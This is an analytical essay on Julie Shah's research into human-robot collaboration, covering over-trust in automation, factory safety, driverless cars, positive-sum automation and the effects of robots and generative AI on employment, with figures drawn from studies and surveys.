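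Practice may help as well. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* describes six blind people who used a guide robot in a Tokyo museum over three weeks. They kept choosing when to follow it and when to act on their own. They had much longer to get to know their robot than the Georgia Tech volunteers, who had minutes, but six people are too few for a general conclusion.

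### Safe enough, but not smart enough

Over-trust is most dangerous when automation is brittle, meaning that it works in the conditions its engineers planned for and fails when those conditions change. Shah's example in the MINDWORKS interview was a mobile robot working around a person who is fitting a part on a car assembly line. The person steps out of position to talk to someone. The robot detects an obstacle, correctly stops, and waits for the space to clear. But the line runs on a schedule, and if the robot arrives ten seconds late, the whole line has to stop. On a line that makes a car a minute, six ten-second delays an hour would mean one fewer car an hour.

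Shah distinguished a robot that is safe enough to work near people from one that is smart enough to be useful there. Collaborative robots, which manufacturers build to work beside people without a safety cage, were safe enough but often not smart enough. A warning beep does not solve the problem, because people may ignore it unless they know the consequences of delay. Shah wanted the robot to predict where the person would be and why, and to move in ways the person could predict.

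Prediction requires data, and Shah said data on human behavior were scarce. A program learning the board game Go can practice in a perfect simulation, but no simulation reproduces people as well. Their behavior can also differ from one city or even one intersection to the next. Her laboratory therefore worked on what she called the small data problem, which is how to learn from the few things people can easily tell a machine.

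She explained the approach with subway trains. In Boston, people call a train inbound until it reaches Park Street, in the middle of the line, and outbound after that. In New York, a train is uptown or downtown until it turns around at the end of the line. The trains move the same way in both cities, so a machine that only watched them could not learn which description a passenger has in mind. But if the passenger marks the point where the label changes, the machine can work out both categories without any other labels. This works well because there are only two categories and one kind of switch, whereas a pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of a car is much harder to describe.

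Learning on the job would make a robot less brittle, and Shah said that teams suffer when engineers hard-code the rules for working with people. But Major cautioned that a system that changes while people are using it can damage the collaboration. This puts the book's two main warnings in conflict, because calibrated trust depends on knowing a machine's limits, and every update can change them. A worker who has learned that the robot always stops for an outstretched arm needs to be told if that changes.

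### The safety door

Shah rejected the idea that accidents come down to a careless person or a bad machine, as the terms "over-trust" and "brittleness" might suggest. She did so when discussing deaths caused by industrial robots, which she said happened a few times every year. She described a typical case, not a named accident, so the details can't be checked against an investigation. A worker forces open the safety door of a robot's cage, goes in while the robot is running, and dies. The first explanation is that the worker broke the rules.

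Shah then asked why the worker had forced the door. The robot was not working properly, so someone had to keep going in to restock it. The rules required a full shutdown each time, and restarting took a long time. The company was also timing the worker and monitoring output. If the robot needed restocking 12 times in an eight-hour shift and each restart took ten minutes, a worker who followed the rules would lose two hours, while one who forced the door would lose almost none. The shortcut also looks safer each time nothing goes wrong, much as each correct direction makes a driver less likely to check the GPS.

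Shah applied psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model to such accidents. In the factory, the slices are the door lock, the shutdown procedure and the supervisor. Investigators should look for the holes in each one instead of stopping at the last person who made a mistake.

The model can also make a factory look safer than it is. If three protections each fail one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together only once in a million. But in Shah's example, pressure to keep up output makes the worker bypass the lock and skip the shutdown, and may also make the supervisor ignore this. The three failures have one cause, so the chance of all three together could be closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. Shah's account shows that the result was predictable, although she called it a "perfect storm", which suggests bad luck.

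Shah said that more training or another warning in the manual would not be enough, and that intelligence in the machine could add another layer of protection. A robot that recognized a person in the cage and stopped would help. But the company could also do a lot without AI, by letting workers restock from outside the cage, shortening the restart, or not penalizing them for the time it takes. Those changes would remove the reason for forcing the door, which a smarter robot would not do, and the robot's ability to detect people could also fail.

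### Cars with and without drivers

Shah applied the evacuation experiment to "cars like Teslas", whose drivers have to understand what the car can perceive and when to take over. *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) also named self-driving cars as likely to be over-trusted. A partly automated car steers and brakes but relies on the driver to catch its mistakes. This gives ordinary drivers the monitoring job that trained pilots find hard, with less time to react. At 65 miles per hour, a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the problem and take the wheel travels about 290 feet in that time. As the car improves, it makes fewer of the mistakes that remind the driver to watch the road.

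A driverless car avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on anyone inside to take over. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Fortune reported the figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

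This is strong evidence against keeping a driver in every car as a matter of principle. It is hard to reconcile with Shah's remark that nobody should want a machine that operates independently, if she meant that a person must always be ready to take the controls. It is easier to reconcile with her broader meaning, because a robotaxi still depends on people to maintain it and, as Major expected, to help when it gets stuck. But the analysis compares driverless cars only with human drivers, so it does not show how either would compare with a partly automated car and an attentive driver. Its evidence on deaths is also weaker than its evidence on injuries. Americans have slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles, so at the average rate human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

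Brittleness remains a problem even in robots that perform well on average. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to the same Fortune report. A closure changes how a familiar road should be driven, and most human drivers know without being told not to pass a line of patrol cars. These are the high-entropy situations that Major and Shah described in 2020. Data was less scarce by then, since Waymo had hundreds of millions of miles of experience, but even that much driving may include few examples of a particular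 kind of closure.

It also matters that several cars made the same mistake. One human driver's confusion is little guide to how the next will drive, but cars that run the same software can all fail in the same place. Unlike human drivers, the cars can all be corrected with one update, but until the company issues it, any more cars it sends will repeat the mistake.

Stopping and waiting, as the factory robot does when it is uncertain, is also less useful here, because a car that stops in a freeway lane can cause a crash. Major and Shah's proposed transmitters would address this more directly by letting road crews and patrol cars broadcast a closure, so an approaching car could leave the freeway before it had to interpret the cones. But a crew will sometimes forget to switch the transmitter on, so the car would still need to recognize a closed road by sight.

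## Factories and jobs: positive-sum automation, 2022 to 2026

Shah was a member of the Task Force on the Work of the Future, which MIT convened in 2018, when some forecasts put up to half of all jobs at risk from automation. The task force concluded in 2020 that new technologies would not necessarily cause mass unemployment, but that automation would support good jobs only with the right policies and business practices, according to *3 Questions*, a March 2023 MIT News interview with Shah and Armstrong. By then the two were running the task force's successor, the Work of the Future Initiative.

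Shah (2021), in *MIT Work of the Future*, gave Massachusetts legislators figures for both parts of that conclusion. About 63% of the jobs people did in 2018 had titles that did not exist in 1940, so the economy had kept creating new work as machines took over old work. But between 1978 and 2016, output per hour rose 66%, while the median worker's pay rose only 9%. The first figure is reassuring about the number of jobs over a lifetime, but less so for someone who loses a job and has to wait for the new kind to appear.

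### Productivity against flexibility

*A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, a March 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article by Armstrong and Shah, starts with a car factory that General Motors (GM) announced in 1982. The plant in Saginaw, Michigan, was supposed to have 4,000 robots and so few people that the lights could stay off. GM expected the robots to raise output per worker by 300% and to switch easily between car models. Instead, production cost more than in plants with thousands of unionized workers. Robots in several GM factories could not tell the models apart and tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs, and the painting robots sprayed each other. GM closed the Saginaw plant in 1992.

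Armstrong and Shah blame a trade-off that they call zero-sum automation, in which a company gains productivity by losing flexibility. A robot repeats a task quickly, but when the product changes, someone has to reprogram and retest it, and that person often works for an outside contractor. Positive-sum automation improves both productivity and flexibility. (Saginaw was worse than zero-sum, since GM got neither.)

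An invented example shows how the loss can outweigh the gain. A factory runs for 40 hours a week and changes products twice.

| Method | Parts per hour | Hours per change | Parts per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 100 | 0.5 | 3,900 |
| Robot, slow to change | 130 | 8 | 3,120 |
| Robot, quick to change | 130 | 1 | 4,940 |

The slow robot is 30% faster than a person but makes 20% fewer parts, because changing products takes up 16 of its 40 hours. It would match hand work if each change took five hours. With only one change a week, even the slow robot would make more parts than hand work, 4,160 to 3,950. Rigid automation can therefore suit a factory that makes the same product all week, but not one that makes many products in small batches.

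The table leaves out wages. If one worker could tend three of the slow robots, that worker would produce 9,360 parts a week, 2.4 times as many as by hand. A company might then still choose inflexible robots if the savings on labor covered the cost of buying and reprogramming them.

Flexibility does not guarantee jobs either. The article defines positive-sum automation by what happens to a production process, so a factory can become faster and easier to reorganize, employ fewer people, and still meet the definition. In the MIT News interview, however, Shah said that choosing between a human and a robot for a job was zero-sum "by definition." *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Shah co-wrote, uses "positive-sum" differently from the article, for change that benefits employers and their employees as well as improving productivity and flexibility.

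### Three remedies

The article's first recommendation is to buy machines that line workers can train and debug, and to teach the workers how. At one American factory, a robot lifts and tilts scientific equipment so that a technician can install sensors without craning her neck. The technician and robot together work at least as fast as the technician alone, but technicians prefer the next station, which has no robot. One explained that she would rather do the steps in a different order but had no way to change the robot's program.

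Shah wants robot programming to require little or no code. In MIT AeroAstro's *Prof. Julie Shah in MIT Spectrum*, she imagines a worker in a mixed-reality headset walking and talking through a job while software turns the demonstration into a program. She calls this "the dream of the future," so it is still a research goal.

G&T Manufacturing, a 20-person company in Ohio, succeeded with more ordinary tools. Its machinists used to lift 40-pound parts in and out of a lathe many times an hour. Robots now do the lifting. A vice president taught himself to program them and then taught the machinists, who adapt stored programs when the product changes. Each machinist now oversees three machines instead of one. Waste has fallen from 12% to less than 1%, and output per worker has more than tripled.

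The G&T case is the article's best evidence that a small firm can be both productive and flexible. But a factory that triples its output per worker needs only a third as many workers to make what it made before. It can keep all its workers busy only if it sells about three times as much. Armstrong and Shah do not report how many machinists G&T employed before and after the change.

Their second recommendation is to let the people who do a job help decide which parts to automate. Mass General Brigham, a hospital system, asked its administrative staff what to automate, and they picked tedious tasks such as tracking referrals and checking that employees' licenses were current. It then trained people, many from the same teams, to program the software. Staff supported the project because it removed work they disliked. They might be less supportive if the software could do most of their work.

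Finally, Armstrong and Shah want companies to stop judging automation by comparing a machine's cost and output with a worker's. They suggest measuring how long the system takes to learn a new task, what it costs to switch processes, and whether the team does better work. Those measures would have exposed the slow robot in the table. They also make it easier for a manager to declare success, since at least one of them usually improves. Some companies in the research were still working out the business case months after installing their robots, which is a good reason to choose the measures beforehand.

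### Inside the factories

Armstrong and Shah based the article on dozens of interviews and site visits. Their initiative also runs an "automation clinic" that takes students into factories. Shah said in a Manufacturing Leadership Council *Dialogue* interview from around early 2024 that it had worked with more than 20 firms in two years, with workforces from 20 to over 1,000.

In one factory, a worker who oversaw several robots told the visitors that his job had become easier and that he could spend 20% of his time thinking about improvements. Shah concluded that people's ability to innovate drives a factory's learning. She had made the same point to the legislators, warning in her slides that innovation stops in a lights-out factory. This is a better reason for keeping people than their dexterity, because it would still apply if robots became dexterous. But the worker was also running machines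 that might once have needed an operator each, and his account doesn't cover anyone who used to work beside him.

The visits help explain how automation succeeds or fails, but they are a poor way to measure how often it does either. Shah told MIT News that one purpose was to "showcase those success stories," and companies with bad experiences may be less willing to admit researchers. In the same interview, she called the mistake of overlooking the trade-off "nearly ubiquitous," so by her own account the successes are unusual.

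Shah judges whether a robot can do a task by whether a person could do it wearing oven mitts. She gave the cost of more dexterous robots as one reason why only one in ten US manufacturers has a robot. *Positive-Sum Automation?* (Armstrong, 2022) took that figure from Census data for 2018. *How companies can pursue 'positive-sum automation'* (Stackpole) reports that robot installations in North America rose 31% in 2021. Companies that already had robots may have bought many of the new ones, so the increase does not show how many firms use robots today.

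The figure is also a share of companies, not workers. According to Shah's slides, small and medium-sized businesses make up 98% of US firms but employ only 43% of the manufacturing workforce, and larger firms are more likely to buy robots. If every large manufacturer had a robot, more than half of manufacturing workers would be at companies with robots, even if hardly any smaller firms used them. "One in ten" fairly describes the share of businesses with robots in 2018, but it probably understates workers' exposure to them.

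### What workers expect

Amazon, a major user of robots, helps pay for this research. In October 2023, MIT announced a partnership with the company, and Shah said the partnership supported graduate students studying new technology in small and medium-sized firms. Amazon also sponsored the survey behind the 2024 paper, though Armstrong and colleagues state that they designed the survey and did the research independently.

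In January 2024, the polling company Ipsos surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, about half of them American. They rated how automation and new technology affected several aspects of their work, and the researchers subtracted the share who saw harm from the share who saw benefit. Among Americans, the result was +30 percentage points for safety and comfort and +35 for learning and career growth, but −1 for pay and −5 for job security. The other eight countries had positive results on all of these. Amazon sponsored the survey but would not have wanted it to show that American workers were worried about their jobs.

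About four in five respondents had office jobs, which limits what the averages can show about factories. All of them were working, so the survey missed people automation had already put out of work.

The nature of the job made a large difference. Workers who often did routine tasks but rarely solved complex problems were slightly negative about job security, at −5 in office jobs and −6 in physical ones. Workers who often did both were positive, at +25 and about +22 respectively. This fits Shah's idea of automating the routine part of a job so that people have more time to solve problems, although people with more interesting jobs may just have better employers.

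The survey also included an experiment about an imaginary technology called Alpha. Everyone read the same description of its possible effects. One group learned only that their employer would introduce it, a second that they could give input on its use, and a third that they could earn a bonus if it made them more productive. On a five-point scale, the first group rated Alpha's likely effect on their jobs at 3.20. The bonus group's rating was 0.05 higher, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The input group's rating was 0.03 lower, which was not statistically significant.

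This only slightly weakens the case for automating from the bottom up. Armstrong and colleagues point out that reading a promise of input is much weaker than having input, and the hospital staff did choose what to automate. Workers' input can also expose a problem without making them like the machine more, as happened with Shah's parts-fetching robot.

### Growing companies and shrinking industries

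Shah told *The Wall Street Journal* that companies that adopt automation successfully end up adding workers as they become more productive and fill more orders, according to a summary that MIT News published with the 2023 interview. Armstrong went further in a 2022 talk reported by Stackpole, saying "We don't see automation displacing workers" and that the opposite was true.

Several studies have found that firms hire more people after adopting new technology. But firms with many orders are more likely to buy robots. In the Manufacturing Leadership Council's *M2030 Perspective*, Shah describes a family-owned factory in Ohio that had enough demand to add machines and perhaps another shift but could not find staff. If it buys a robot and later hires, the orders may explain both. She also writes that a new robot needs more labor and skill in the short term, because a team may spend months adjusting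 it, so some of the extra hiring could be temporary.

Even if robots cause a firm to grow, its rivals may shrink. Suppose two companies each employ 100 people to make 1,000 parts a day. One installs robots, cuts the labor it needs per part by 40%, lowers its price and raises sales to 1,800 parts a day. It now employs 108 people. The rival's sales fall to 400, so it needs only 40 people. A researcher who visited only the first company would find more output and more jobs, but total employment at the two companies has fallen from 200 to 148. If the rival's sales stayed at 400, the first company would need to sell about 2,670 parts a day to bring the total back to 200, and the market would have to grow by more than half.

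The best-known evidence that this happens comes from France. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo studied 55,390 manufacturing firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters expanded employment, but at their competitors' expense, and the overall effect on industry employment was negative. Armstrong and colleagues cite this study for the link between technology and productivity within firms, but the negative industry result is more relevant to whether automation reduces employment.

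Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar loss in the United States in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which compared local labor markets with more and less exposure to industrial robots from 1990. They estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the employed share of the population by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The more exposed areas had not followed different trends before 1990, which makes it less likely that the robots arrived in places already in decline.

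So Shah's statement about successful adopters can be true even if Armstrong's broader one is false. Neither study tests positive-sum automation directly, since most robots of those years were the inflexible kind that he and Shah criticize. More flexible robots might create more new work, or they might spread to small firms and displace people there too. The task force's optimism also depended on productivity raising incomes and people spending the money on things that others have to make. This spending can replace the lost jobs, but often in another industry or town. The pay figures Shah showed the legislators give little reason to expect most workers to share the gains automatically.

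### The price of a robot in 2026

For now, the cost of robots protects more jobs than their lack of ability does. *What work can robots do?* (2026), an index from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. Those tasks take up 34% of all working hours. But robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. For example, a robot can weld, but automating the rest of a welder's job, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as the person, according to 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the index.

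Anthropic expects the 0.3% to take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, about 3% a year according to the Korean report. Over 40 years, that adds up to a drop of roughly 70%. If prices fell by 10% a year instead, they would drop as far in about 12 years, so the forecast depends heavily on whether mass production changes the trend.

The index fits Shah's account of the present, in which robots are expensive and work best in surroundings arranged for them. The history fits less well, because over the past 50 years wages and employment fell further behind in jobs more exposed to robots. Foreign competition hit many of the same factory jobs, so robots may not have caused all of the difference, but the pattern agrees with the American and French studies.

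Humanoid robots are the main attempt to change these costs. A human-shaped robot could in principle work in a factory built for people, without the expensive redesign that other robots need. Alexander (2026) notes in *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is in early production. In a *New York Times* interview excerpted by MIT News, Armstrong called humanoids "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" and thought their chance of transforming car manufacturing "quite small." That is a good objection to using a humanoid just to sort parts, but it is weaker for a factory that needs one robot to do many small jobs, and falling prices would weaken it further.

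Those were Armstrong's views, not Shah's. Shah told the *Times*, according to another MIT News excerpt, that the biggest gains for American manufacturing would come from using robots to help people do their best work instead of replacing them.

### Young workers and generative AI

Generative AI affects office jobs that robots largely do not. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses from AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

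The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mainly use AI to complement their own work. This is the closest thing to large-scale support for Shah's distinction between automation and augmentation, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say it is still a correlation. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data.

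Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Workplace visits and surveys can miss this, because everyone the researchers meet might be satisfied with the new technology while the people who would have joined them are looking for jobs elsewhere. AI that augments experienced workers could even contribute to the drop in hiring, if those workers no longer need junior colleagues to do the simpler tasks.

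Shah's comments on generative AI and jobs are brief by comparison. In the interview from around early 2024, she said that her initiative had just formed a working group of academics and business leaders to study how generative AI could lead to better jobs and wider access to technology. The group planned to meet quarterly, and researchers were already studying how companies used the tools. She did not predict how many jobs AI would create or remove.

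Two of her MIT colleagues, Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan, argue in MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* (October 2026) that the choice between the two is now too narrow. It made sense when AI helped with single tasks, they say, but AI agents can now carry out whole workflows while people supervise them. They urge companies to use the time saved to develop new products, markets and jobs instead of only cutting costs. This is close to what Armstrong and Shah recommended for factories, and it has the same limit, since one company's new products add jobs to the economy only if they do more than take customers from its competitors.
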